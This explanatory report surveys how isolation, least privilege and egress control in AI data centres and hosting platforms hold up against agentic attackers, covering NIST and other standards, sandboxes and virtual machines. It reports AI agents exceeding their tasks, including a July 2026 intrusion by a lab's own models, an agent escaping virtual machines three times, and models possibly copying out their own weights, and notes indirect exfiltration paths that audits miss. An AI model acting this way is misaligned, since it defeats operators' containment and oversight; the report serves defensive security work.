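# Isolation, least privilege and egress control in AI infrastructure, and whether they suffice against agentic attackers

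## What AI infrastructure is and what the three controls do

AI infrastructure is the computers, networks, storage and supporting services on which organisations train, test, store and serve AI models. Most of its safeguards, which security standards call controls, are older than the models, and three of them do much to contain intruders. Isolation keeps programs, customers and networks apart, so that a compromise of one does not reach the others. Least privilege gives each person or program only the access that its task needs. Egress control restricts and monitors what leaves a system. Engineers designed these controls to stop human intruders and the viruses and scripts that humans write. Operators of AI infrastructure now also face AI agents that can carry out an intrusion with little or no human direction.

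### The four zones of an AI data centre

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) numbered SP 800-239, divides an AI data centre into four zones. The scheme is adapted from NIST's earlier work on supercomputers. The computing zone holds the accelerators (specialised chips that do the arithmetic) and the fast networks that join them. The data storage zone holds everything the models consume and produce. The access zone connects the data centre to the outside world and checks the identity of users and administrators. The management zone contains the job schedulers, identity services and logs, and administrators use it to configure and monitor the other zones. The draft does not cover the building, its power and cooling, or the people who work there.

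For a training job, the laboratory brings in raw text, images and video through a data transfer node, a gateway in the access zone that moves large volumes between external and internal storage. The data goes to the storage zone, usually into object storage, a comparatively cheap system that supports only two basic operations, putting an object in and getting it out. A scheduler then assigns the job to a group of servers in the computing zone. The servers convert the raw data into tokens, the small units that a model processes, and the accelerators process the tokens and adjust the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model. Thousands of accelerators must exchange intermediate results throughout the job, so a lot of traffic stays inside the building.

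Such a run can take weeks or months. In the largest installations, hardware fails daily, sometimes hourly, and Guo and Tomlinson note that one failed machine can halt the whole run. The job therefore periodically saves a copy of the half-trained model, called a checkpoint, so that after a failure it can resume from the latest one instead of starting again.

An AI gateway in the access zone receives the customer's request. The gateway tracks and limits usage, filters content and passes the request to a server in the computing zone, where the model's weights are already loaded in fast memory. If the answer depends on material outside the model, such as a company's own documents, the system first retrieves it from internal storage or an external source. The reply goes back through the gateway, and the operator often logs both request and reply for security and audit.

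An agent is a model with tools that let it take actions, such as running a program or calling another service, to pursue a goal. Some of the code it runs is code it has just written and nobody has reviewed, so operators commonly give it a sandbox, which is an isolated environment for running untrusted code.

Guo and Tomlinson judge that the access zone of an AI data centre is more exposed than a supercomputer's because it has to handle public requests and steadily exchange data with outside parties. They also find that no established standards exist specifically for the security of such data centres.

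### Platforms that run strangers' code

A model-hosting platform's business is to accept other people's files and programs, whereas a laboratory's data centre runs mostly software that its own staff wrote or chose. The best-known such platform is Hugging Face, where anyone can publish models and data. It hosts over three million models, one million datasets and two million small applications, according to its *Hub documentation*. Users can deploy any application written in Python or packaged with Docker, a tool that bundles a program with everything it needs to run, and can request accelerators for it on demand. The company had 13 million users in 2025, according to its review of open-source activity on Hugging Face (2026).

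Uploaded datasets can be a risk, as applications are, because the platform's own machines process them and some include code that tells those machines how to load them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) identifies this processing pipeline as the place where AI platforms are uniquely exposed, and the intrusion of July 2026 began there. A hosting platform's service depends on running unknown programs, so it can't forbid them as a bank can, and it relies on isolation more than most organisations do.

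Shared hardware adds a problem of trust between parties who may never deal with one another directly. Guo and Tomlinson describe customers who want their data kept private, model owners who want their weights kept safe on machines that someone else runs, and operators who have to guard those machines against hostile code from customers.

### What is worth protecting

Most lists of assets to protect start with the model's weights. RAND, a US research organisation, describes them in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) as the parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Training is expensive, and anyone who copies the weights gets the result without paying for it. A rival can also get part of the value without a break-in, by sending the model huge numbers of ordinary queries and training a cheaper imitation on the replies. Guo and Tomlinson count this among the threats to AI data centres,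 but the three controls do little to prevent it because it uses access that the operator has deliberately granted.

A long training run produces many checkpoints. They deserve the same protection as finished weights but are easier to overlook because engineers think of them as backups. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis by the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, describes a checkpoint as both a recovery mechanism and a portable copy of the model.

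Training data is expensive to collect and prepare. Attackers may want to steal a copy or corrupt the data, since corrupted data can make a model unreliable. Customer data includes users' prompts, the replies they receive and the private files they store on a platform. The logs that security teams use to spot attacks contain the same material, so they need protection too.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove an identity and carry its permissions. Intruders look for them because they give access to other systems. The most powerful credentials belong to the management plane, the systems that administer all the others. The management plane includes small controllers on each server's motherboard that can restart the machine, replace its firmware and change how it boots, independently of the operating system. An intruder who controls the management plane can extend a compromise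 across the whole cluster.

Research methods are the hardest item to define. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. An organisation can hold weights on a few secured servers, but methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and employees' memories, and they can leak in a conversation or through a glimpse of a screen. Network controls cover only some of those routes. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods, because a model carries traces of how its makers built it.

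### The three controls

Isolation works at several scales. A sandbox confines a single program. Virtual machines let several customers share one physical computer while each sees only its own virtual machine. Segmentation divides a network into parts and restricts the traffic between them so that, for instance, a server handling public requests has no route to the storage that holds checkpoints. In every case, the operator accepts that something inside the boundary may go wrong and tries to contain the damage. But the boundary is usually software, which has flaws of its own, and Guo and Tomlinson list attacks in which an intruder breaks out of a virtual machine into the physical computer that runs it.

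NIST's glossary defines *least privilege* as limiting the permissions of users, and of processes acting for them, to the minimum necessary to accomplish assigned tasks. A training job that reads one dataset and writes checkpoints to one folder should hold a credential that allows only those two things and expires when the job ends. This requires knowing in advance what a task needs, which is manageable for a program that does the same thing every night but much harder for an agent that chooses its own steps.

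Egress control restricts outbound traffic. MITRE D3FEND, a public catalogue of defensive techniques, defines *Outbound Traffic Filtering* as restricting traffic from a private machine or network towards untrusted ones, commonly through firewall rules. An operator can filter by destination, content or volume. The strict version is an allowlist, which names the permitted destinations and blocks the rest. Guo and Tomlinson add that some high-security data centres could cap the rate at which data passes through their gateways. A cap slows the removal of a large file such as a set of model weights, but does almost nothing to protect a research method that fits on a page.

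### One intrusion, stage by stage

Suppose a stranger uploads a file to a hosting platform, and a flaw in the processing software lets the file run code on one of the platform's machines. Upload checks and quick patching of known flaws, rather than the three controls, are the main ways to prevent this. Isolation limits what the intruder gains by breaking in. If the platform processes each file in its own sandbox and destroys the sandbox afterwards, the intruder gets a few minutes of access to an environment that contains only the file they uploaded.

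If the sandbox fails, the intruder looks for other machines to reach and for credentials that give access to them, which security engineers call lateral movement. Segmentation removes most of the routes, but the processing machine still has to fetch datasets from somewhere. Least privilege limits what the intruder can do over that remaining route. Stealing the machine's credential gains the intruder very little if it opens only the dataset the machine is working on, but gives them access to the whole cluster if an administrator once granted the credential that access to save time.

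In the last stage, an intruder who has found something valuable has to get it out, and an allowlist leaves few places to send it. Egress control can also matter much earlier, because intruders often steer their code from outside over a network connection. MITRE ATT&CK's *Filter Network Traffic* mitigation lists blocking such connections as a purpose of outbound filtering, alongside preventing data theft. Someone who wants to corrupt training data does not need to send anything out, so stopping this sabotage depends on isolation and least privilege.

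The arrangement is an example of defence in depth, in which several controls serve the same goal so that if one fails, the others can still work. It is effective partly because each further barrier takes time and skill to get past, and many human intruders run short of one or the other.

### Attackers that are AI agents

An agentic attacker is an AI agent system that carries out an intrusion with little or no human direction. The term applies regardless of who started the system or whether they intended an attack.

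In one, the agents belong to an outsider. A criminal group or a state picks a target, and the agents find a way in, collect credentials and move between machines. Like any other outsider, they start outside the access zone. Hugging Face concluded from its own case that such tools make a broad, patient, multi-stage campaign cheaper to run, and run it at machine speed. This weakens defence in depth to the extent that it relied on intruders getting tired.

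In the other, the agent is a laboratory's own model, which goes beyond its task during training, testing or use and breaks through a security boundary in the process. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, calls this a "control incident". The defining feature is that the agent takes significant uninstructed actions, meaning ones that neither its operator nor any adversary directed. If an outsider has hijacked the agent, for example with commands hidden in a document it reads, the guidance counts the resulting actions as instructed, so the case belongs with the outsider's attacks.

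A laboratory's own model does not need to break in, because it already runs in the computing zone with processing power, whatever credentials its task requires and perhaps a few permitted network destinations. Guo and Tomlinson therefore class autonomous agents as "insiders", alongside employees and contractors. The same agent can be an insider on one network and an outside attacker on another. For example, Hugging Face attributed the July 2026 intrusion to an unknown party's agents, and OpenAI then identified them as its own models, which it had been running in an internal test of their hacking ability.

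NIST, NSA and CISA recommend largely familiar measures against agents that exceed their task. They advise operators to give an agent only the access its task requires, discard infrastructure after a single use, restrict network access to a strict allowlist where possible, and send the remaining traffic through a monitored gateway. They also advise operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities.

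Whether that advice is sound depends on whether the three controls are enough when an organisation applies them well, and on whether organisations do apply them well. If an agent gets through by using a permission that somebody forgot to withdraw, the organisation has applied the controls badly, and a correct configuration might have stopped the agent. But an agent can also get through by using a zero-day, a flaw in the sandbox software not yet known to its maker, even if the operator has done everything the standards ask.

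## What the security standards require, and whom they bind

Security standards usually set requirements with blanks for each organisation to fill in, rather than exact settings that an engineer could copy into a firewall. An assessor later checks the organisation's systems against its answers. Two AI laboratories can therefore meet the same standard and have very different protection. Judging whether an operator "did what the standards require" before an intrusion means knowing which requirements applied and how the operator filled in the blanks.

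### From catalogue to checklist

Much of the work in this field draws on NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, usually cited as SP 800-53. NIST first published this catalogue in 2005 and issued the fifth revision in 2020. It sorts controls into twenty families, of which access control (AC) and system and communications protection (SC) matter most here. Each control has a short statement of what an organisation must do, a discussion, and often enhancements, which are stricter or more specific additions. For example, SC-7(5) is the fifth enhancement of the seventh SC control. NIST issued a minor update, release 5.2.0, in August 2025, but the controls it added concern how developers build and repair software.

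Many controls in the catalogue have blanks that the organisation is meant to fill in. AC-6(7) requires an organisation to review users' privileges and remove those no longer needed, but the organisation chooses how often and for which users. A laboratory could therefore comply by reviewing its agents' credentials every week, or by reviewing only its staff accounts every three years.

Organisations implement only part of the catalogue. NIST's companion volume SP 800-53B offers three baselines, low, moderate and high, for systems where a breach would do limited, serious or severe harm. The organisation rates its system separately for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the highest rating decides the baseline. STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, a searchable copy of the catalogue, places least privilege (AC-6) in the moderate and high baselines only, and boundary protection (SC-7)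 in all three. The deny-by-default enhancement to SC-7 starts at moderate. CSF Tools' *SC-7(5): Deny By Default / Allow By Exception* gives that placement for the fourth revision, and the fifth kept it. If a laboratory rates a research cluster as low because it holds no customer data, the baseline requires neither least privilege nor an allowlist there, even if the cluster stores partly trained model weights.

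When a control leaves details open, someone has to set them, and sometimes a powerful customer does. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, does this in *Access Control*. AC-6(8) forbids software to run with higher privileges than the person who starts it, but leaves open which software the rule covers. FedRAMP applies the rule to all software except what the provider has explicitly documented as an exception.

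An overlay adapts the controls to a particular kind of system. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, overlay writers can select controls from the catalogue, modify them for unusual risks, add guidance for implementers, and set values that the catalogue leaves blank. NIST's overlay for supercomputers, SP 800-234, starts from the moderate baseline.

Next, assessors check each control by following a procedure in another companion volume, SP 800-53A. They examine documents and settings, interview the staff responsible and test the mechanism itself. A senior official then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and, if it is, authorises the system to operate. The organisation is supposed to keep monitoring the system after that.

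The catalogue's deny-by-default enhancement is a single sentence that requires blocking traffic unless an exception permits it. The moderate baseline includes it, and an overlay for agents might add that it applies to each sandbox as well as to the outer edge of the network. A laboratory that tests coding agents in sandboxes then defines its own exceptions, such as allowing the sandboxes to reach the internal package store and the logging service. The assessor reads the firewall rules, asks who approves exceptions, and tries to reach an unlisted address from inside a sandbox. If the attempt fails, the control passes. This test shows that the firewall enforces the list, but not whether the list is a good one. An assessor could pass the system without noticing that the package store fetches files from the internet on request, which gives the sandboxes an indirect path out.

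### The main controls on the three subjects

The table paraphrases the controls most directly relevant to isolation, least privilege and egress. The examples do not come from the catalogue.

| Control | What the organisation must do | Example in AI infrastructure | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-3, access enforcement | Enforce the access permissions it has approved, for users and for processes acting for them | The storage system refuses to open a checkpoint for an account that has no approved access to it | Low, moderate, high |
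| AC-4, information flow enforcement | Control where information may travel, within the system and between connected systems | Customer prompts may pass from the gateway to the serving machines and the logs, but not into the store of training data | Moderate, high |
| AC-6, least privilege | Allow users and processes only the access that their assigned tasks need | A job that evaluates one model can read that model's weights and no others | Moderate, high |
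| SC-7, boundary protection | Monitor and control traffic at external connections and key internal ones, separate the public-facing parts, and connect to the outside only through managed devices | The AI gateway has its own subnetwork, with a firewall between it and the computing zone | Low, moderate, high |
| SC-7(5), deny by default | Block inbound and outbound traffic unless an approved exception permits it | An agent's sandbox can reach an internal store of approved software packages and nothing else | Moderate, high |
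| SC-7(10), prevent exfiltration | Prevent information from leaving without authorisation, and test this at an interval it chooses | The security team tries to move a dummy file the size of a set of weights out of the storage zone | None |
| SC-39, process isolation | Keep a separate execution domain for every running process | One customer's job cannot read the memory of another customer's job on the same server | Low, moderate, high |

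AC-3 requires only that a system enforce permissions somebody has already approved. If an administrator has granted an account too much access, a system that satisfies AC-3 will enforce that grant, even for an attacker who has taken over the account. AC-6 is meant to prevent the excessive grant. AC-4 covers cases where a program needs to read something but doesn't need to pass it on. For example, a model-serving process has to read the weights, but a flow rule can stop it from sending them to the access zone.

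SC-39 also requires less than it seems to. According to NIST, an organisation can satisfy it by giving each process its own address space, which commercial operating systems can already do. This keeps ordinary programs from interfering with each other, but it is poor evidence that a sandbox will hold code that attempts to escape. The catalogue mentions sandboxing and virtual machines as further ways to isolate processes, and an enhancement calls for hardware separation, which NIST considers generally harder to compromise than software separation. The basic control does not require a laboratory to use these stronger methods for its agents.

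The first half of control enhancement SC-7(10) requires the organisation to prevent exfiltration, which nobody can demonstrate they have done completely. The suggested techniques are more modest: monitoring for unusual volumes or types of traffic, disconnecting external interfaces when they aren't needed, and running penetration tests, in which hired specialists attack the system. None of the three baselines in SP 800-53B includes the enhancement, so an organisation can implement the full high baseline without ever testing whether someone could steal its model weights over the network.

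Other optional enhancements suit AI laboratories unusually well. AC-3(2) requires two authorised people to approve a sensitive action, which could include exporting model weights. SC-7(9) requires an organisation to detect and block outgoing traffic that threatens other people's systems, and to identify the internal user behind it. It was written with infected or misused office computers in mind, but it applies equally to an AI agent that attacks a third party from inside its developer's network. Some of the stricter flow controls under AC-4, by contrast, come from military and intelligence practice, and NIST warns that ordinary commercial products generally lack them.

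### Broader standards and what their certificates attest

SP 800-53 is the most detailed of the widely used general standards. Others set broader goals and leave more of the method to the organisation. Companies are more likely to name these others on their security pages because some of them lead to a certificate or a report.

The international standard ISO/IEC 27001 mainly covers how an organisation manages information security. The organisation must assess its risks, choose controls to treat them, assign responsibility and keep reviewing the result. An annex lists 93 reference controls, including privileged access, network segregation and data leakage prevention, but describes each in only a sentence or so. The organisation records which controls it applies and justifies the ones it omits. An accredited body then issues a certificate, normally for three years, with smaller audits in between.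 The certificate shows that the organisation runs such a management system within a stated scope, which may cover the customer-facing service and leave out the research cluster. Anyone relying on the certificate should therefore read the scope first.

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a service provider, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The criteria are broad. One concerns restricting the transmission and removal of information to authorised users, and the provider describes its own controls for doing this. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether those controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they operated over a period, commonly three months to a year. A Type 2 report is much better evidence, but it covers only past months and controls that the provider selected.

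The NIST Cybersecurity Framework is more general than either. Version 2.0, published in 2024, lists 106 desired outcomes under six headings (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover). A single outcome covers managing and reviewing permissions, least privilege and the separation of duties, and readers need a catalogue such as SP 800-53 to learn how to achieve it. NIST issues no certificate for the Framework, so a company that describes itself as "aligned" with it is reporting its own judgement.

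The AI Controls Matrix (2025), published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, contains 243 control objectives in 18 domains. It assigns them to the different parties in a service, such as the cloud provider, the model's developer and the company building an application on the model. This division is useful for hosted models, where each party can easily assume that another has handled a control. Companies can publish a self-assessment in the Alliance's registry or obtain outside certification, which carries much more weight.

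### Where the standards fit AI badly

The Foundation for American Innovation surveyed these standards in February 2026 and concluded that the most commonly used ones were not written for AI training. In its view, they have proved effective in the environments they were written for, and many of their control families remain foundational. The difficulty is with their assumptions about architecture, where an operator can enforce a rule, and what the operator can see.

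A firewall at the edge of a data centre is useful for inspecting traffic only if the traffic that matters passes through it. In a training cluster, most of the data moves between accelerators inside the building, over networks with no point at which to inspect it, so segmentation and inspection become less useful. Monitoring tools that work on an office network may also be unable to keep up with the volume. Even when the operator detects an intruder, stopping a training run to investigate wastes expensive computing time, so the operator has a reason to hesitate, which most incident plans don't cover.

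The Foundation also finds that the standards do not define weights, checkpoints or training runs, which are among the most valuable assets, as critical data. There is no common vocabulary for incidents such as the manipulation of a checkpoint, and the management plane gets too little attention. Accelerators, network cards and switches all run firmware that the operator has to trust, and the few companies that make them face little pressure from buyers to accept stricter security terms. Electronic equipment also gives off signals that a sophisticated state may be able to pick up and interpret, and data centre standards seldom require enough protection against this outside classified sites.

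Not all of this calls for a new standard. A laboratory can already protect checkpoints under the existing catalogue by rating the storage that holds them as high-impact and applying AC-6 and SC-7 to it, which is close to what the Foundation recommends. Better wording would not protect the accelerator networks, however, if their hardware has no place to enforce it.

For now, the Foundation advises laboratories to start from the high baseline, document where accelerator and management networks need substitute controls, and isolate the management plane as a "Tier-0" network, meaning one whose compromise gives control of everything else. This is sensible advice, but a laboratory that followed it would still have to choose to add SC-7(10). The analysis covers only data centres that a single company owns and uses to train frontier models. It leaves out model serving and hardware shared between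 customers, so it is less useful to a platform such as Hugging Face, whose risks come largely from strangers' code. Because it compares documents with an architecture, it provides evidence of where the standards stop fitting but doesn't measure how often systems that follow them are breached.

### The AI standards in preparation

NIST is slowly developing the overlays that the Foundation would like to see. The project, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS), was previously called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). NIST renamed it on 20 October 2026, after an executive order instructed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Its five proposed overlays cover the use of generative models, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents working together, and the security of AI developers.

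The overlay for developers matters most to laboratories. NIST intends to map SP 800-53 onto its existing guidance on secure model development, which identifies the security-critical parts of a model, and onto its draft guidance on misuse. But in October 2026, the newest text the project listed was an annotated outline from January about predictive AI, meaning systems that recommend products or assess loan applications. Operators still had no official overlay for agents.

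The Cyber AI Profile is a separate NIST project that builds on the Cybersecurity Framework. A profile prioritizes the Framework's general outcomes for a particular setting. NIST published a preliminary draft in December 2025 and held a second workshop in January 2026. The draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and withstanding attacks that use AI. It can help a security team decide what to work on first, but the team still needs a catalogue of controls.

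SP 800-239, the draft by Guo and Tomlinson, is the only one of these NIST projects specifically about AI data centres. It responds to the White House's AI Action Plan, which called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and was open for public comment from 27 July to 25 September 2026. It analyses threats and makes some basic recommendations, but contains no controls for operators to comply with. It recommends, for instance, that operators verify firmware with a tamper-resistant hardware component, process sensitive data inside encrypted areas of a chip, adopt zero trust (checking every request, even from inside the network) and require a person to approve critical actions such as deploying a new model.

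Guo and Tomlinson describe the draft as groundwork for later guidelines and intend to reuse the supercomputer overlay. That overlay starts from a moderate baseline, which suits a machine that many scientists share for open research but looks low for model weights that a foreign intelligence service might want to steal. For such weights, the Foundation's preference for the high baseline seems better. The proposed SL5 standard, meant to protect against the most capable states, goes further than either baseline.

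### Legal duties

US federal agencies must follow NIST's standards under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014. Everyone else may use SP 800-53 voluntarily, according to its opening pages. It binds private companies mostly through contracts, since a provider that wants to sell cloud services to federal agencies generally needs FedRAMP's approval. That approval applies to the service the agencies buy, but it need not cover the cluster where the company trains its next model or the sandbox where it tests that model's hacking ability.

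The European Union's AI Act imposes a more direct duty. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses systemic risk. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce this duty in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

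The Act doesn't specify what "adequate" means. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, supplies most of the detail. A company that signs its safety and security chapter sets a security goal, which names the attackers it intends to withstand and must include at least insiders and outsiders without state backing. It then adopts measures to meet that goal. Those in the code's appendix overlap heavily with the three controls:

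- keeping a register of every device and location that holds the weights
- limiting access to the weights to the people and software that need it, and auditing that access at least every six months
- hardening the interfaces through which anyone can reach unreleased weights, for example by limiting the rate of output
- placing sandboxes around the models themselves, to reduce the risk that a model copies its own weights out

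The last of these treats the laboratory's own model as a potential insider, which is notable in a document from 2025. A signatory may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives. It may also omit the entire security commitment for a model less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

Companies must have adequate security whether or not they sign the code, which is voluntary. The code gives signatories a convenient way to demonstrate compliance. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, has to convince the Commission in another way that its security is adequate.

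California took a different approach with SB 53, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders, and how it takes account of national and international standards. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law makes a company's own commitments binding but sets no minimum for them, so a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury.

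Both laws concern companies that develop very large models. A hosting platform that trains no such model falls outside these duties, even if it stores many models made by others. No AI-specific rule in either law requires it to isolate the programs that strangers upload. General law still applies, such as the EU's data protection regulation, which requires security appropriate to the risk wherever an organisation processes personal data.

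### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments to AI safety practices. The companies promised to put controls in place, monitor them internally, submit to independent audits and have their boards oversee the results. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the accord is "morally binding" and that federal legislation could follow.

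The accord itself contained no dates, but the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team that monitors model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

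A company that misses these dates breaks a public promise to the president, which may hurt it politically, but the pledges carry no legal penalty. They also lack detail. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the five commitments names a security standard, and "technical safety controls" could mean filters on a model's answers as easily as segmentation of the network that holds its weights. Oddly, the companies are to hire auditors a month before they must have the standards that an auditor would normally check them against. A generous reading is that the auditors can help shape those standards. That would be useful, but someone else would then have to judge the standards independently.

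### What an audit can establish

Even if auditors examine isolation, privileges and egress and find no problems, their finding covers only the systems and period they examined. An engineer may open a firewall port the following week to fix a failing job and forget to close it. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate would remain valid, and a Type 2 SOC 2 report would still describe the earlier period correctly.

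This matters more in AI infrastructure than in most places because so much of it changes. Guo and Tomlinson observe that traditional audits rely on snapshots, while AI data centres have frequent model updates, continuous learning and data spread over many storage systems. They call for automatic, real-time logging of every interaction with the data and for reports on who had administrative access, but acknowledge that this will be hard to do without slowing computation.

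Logs of this kind would show an auditor what happened, including changes to permissions that nobody approved. They are weaker evidence that a barrier would hold, since a sandbox that no one has attacked produces clean logs whether or not it has a flaw. Stronger evidence requires attacking the barrier. The organisation can try to reach a forbidden address from inside a sandbox, use an expired credential, or send a dummy file past the egress filter, and repeat the attempt after each change to the system. SC-7(10) already requires such tests, but the organisation chooses how often to run them, so a yearly test satisfies the wording. Some security engineers want automated tests that run continuously.

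Auditors also work from samples. Inspecting, say, forty accounts out of several thousand is a sound way to estimate how well an organisation manages its accounts overall, but it can miss the one badly managed account an intruder needs. An AI agent can check every account it can see, including those the auditor did not sample.

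## Isolation of workloads, tenants and networks

An ordinary operating system already satisfies SP 800-53's basic control on process isolation, so an operator that wants a stronger boundary has to choose one. The options, roughly from weakest to strongest, are separate processes, containers, virtual machines, separate hardware and physically disconnected networks. With each step, workloads share less and an intruder has less to attack, but the system becomes slower, more expensive or less convenient. On a commercial platform, the boundary often has to separate tenants, the customers who rent space on the same machines.

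### Processes and containers

A process is a running program. The operating system gives each process its own memory, and starting one takes a few milliseconds. Processes on the same machine share nearly everything else, including files, the network connection, the processor and the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls access to the other shared resources. An intruder who takes over a process may not need to get past any other defense, because the process can already read every file that its user account can read.

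The shared processor can leak data too. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) covers three flaws that could expose one process's data to another. Google Cloud told customers to fix them by patching their operating systems, then stopping and restarting their virtual machines.

An operator can tighten the boundary by denying a process access to most files and network destinations. Anthropic's sandbox-runtime confines an agent on a user's own computer in this way and filters its connections by internet domain, according to *Tracekit Box* (2026). This approach is attractive because it is fast. *Sandlock* (2026), which proposes a similar tool, notes that an agent may run a Python command lasting only 50 milliseconds, too short a task in some cases to justify setting up a container or virtual machine.

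A container is a group of processes with its own files, list of running programs and network addresses, and the kernel limits how much memory and processor time it can use. But all the containers on a machine share that kernel, so one flaw in it, or in the software that starts containers, can let an intruder out. *CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881* (2025) is a bulletin from AWS, Amazon's cloud company, about three flaws in a widely used program that starts containers. AWS wrote that it "does not consider containers a security boundary" and does not use them to separate customers, so it saw no risk of one customer reaching another. Customers who relied on containers to separate their own workloads still had to update. For the part of AWS's machine-learning service that serves models, the corrected version arrived on 25 November, almost three weeks after the bulletin.

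Souppaya, Morello and Scarfone (2017) had earlier taken a more favorable view of containers. In a draft of NIST's *Application Container Security Guide*, they judged that most container software isolates containers effectively, but recommended as an extra precaution that each kernel run only containers of a single sensitivity level. The two views are compatible. A laboratory can reasonably use containers to stop its own data-cleaning jobs from interfering with each other, but a job that handles model weights shouldn't share a kernel with an agent running unreviewed code.

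Google's gVisor puts a second, smaller kernel between the container and the host's kernel to handle most of the program's requests. *ClawLess* (2026) counts 37 published vulnerabilities in standard Docker containers over ten years, five of them with severity scores above 9 out of 10, and only one in gVisor. Such counts partly reflect how many people use a product and search it for flaws, so the true difference is probably smaller. The extra layer also slows some work. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, found that reading files in sequence took about 20 to 40 percent longer. Users barely noticed, because the agents spent most of their time waiting for replies from a model.

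### Virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on virtual hardware. Software called a hypervisor provides that hardware and divides the physical machine (the host) among the virtual machines (its guests). To escape, an intruder who controls a guest's kernel still has to find a flaw in the hypervisor, the virtual devices or the host's kernel. This gives the intruder less to attack than a container does, but guests still share the host's processor and memory.

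Engineers have tried to further reduce the code an attacker can target. *Firecracker* describes how Amazon's engineers replaced QEMU, a program that supplies virtual devices and then had more than 1.4 million lines of code, with a much smaller program. The new program runs microVMs, stripped-down virtual machines that each add less than 5 megabytes of memory overhead and start running an application in under 125 milliseconds. Several services that run code for AI agents now use Firecracker.

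Firecracker reduces overhead partly by leaving out devices. It does not support graphics processors, according to *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026). It therefore suits the code that an agent writes, but the agent's model needs accelerators and has to run behind a different boundary.

AWS also surrounds each microVM with a second barrier, a program called the jailer, in case a guest breaks out. In January 2026, AWS disclosed a flaw in the jailer itself (*CVE-2026-1386*, 2026). The jailer is still useful, since an intruder would normally need a flaw in the microVM as well. But a capable AI agent has already escaped from ordinary virtual machines. Dinaburg (2026), in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, reports a test in which the agent got out three times, the last time from a machine running the newest available software.

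### The price of starting fresh

The safest way to run untrusted code is usually to create a new environment for every task. *Nanvix* (2026), a paper on an experimental operating system, measured how long a small web program took to answer one request when nothing was already running. It then replayed a minute of traffic from a commercial cloud, with a new environment for each request, and estimated how many servers each method would need.

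| Environment | Median time to first reply | Servers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | 3 ms | 1 |
| gVisor | 161 ms | 500 |
| Firecracker, started from scratch | 1,055 ms | 100 |
| Firecracker, restored from a saved state | 69 ms | 100 |
| Nanvix | 28 ms | 5 |

The Firecracker time is far longer than Amazon's 125 milliseconds because it includes setting up the network and answering the request. The server estimates are pessimistic, since real operators keep some environments running between requests, and they come from the developers of Nanvix, the system that did well. Nanvix is also an early prototype that runs each program on a single processor core. But its guests do run in virtual machines, which suggests that most of the delay comes from starting a full copy of Linux inside the virtual machine rather than from the virtual machine itself.

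Operators who can't accept the delay of starting a new sandbox may reuse old ones. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) warns that reusing a sandbox across users lets one user's session contaminate the next, and recommends keeping a pool of unused sandboxes already running. This avoids the delay but takes up memory while the sandboxes are idle. *SideKernel* (2026) reports, on anecdotal evidence, that most people who use AI coding agents run them without any sandbox.

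### Separate hardware and disconnected networks

Giving each tenant its own server prevents a hypervisor flaw from exposing one tenant to another. Tenants still share the network, the storage and the systems that administer the servers, so an intruder has to attack one of those to reach another tenant. The server may also pass from one tenant to the next. Guo and Tomlinson warn that renting out whole machines gives a customer the access needed to tamper with firmware, the low-level software that starts the machine. Tampered firmware can remain after the operating system is reinstalled and even after the disk is replaced, so the operator has to check the firmware between customers. Dedicated servers also mean that expensive accelerators sometimes sit idle, because other tenants can't use them.

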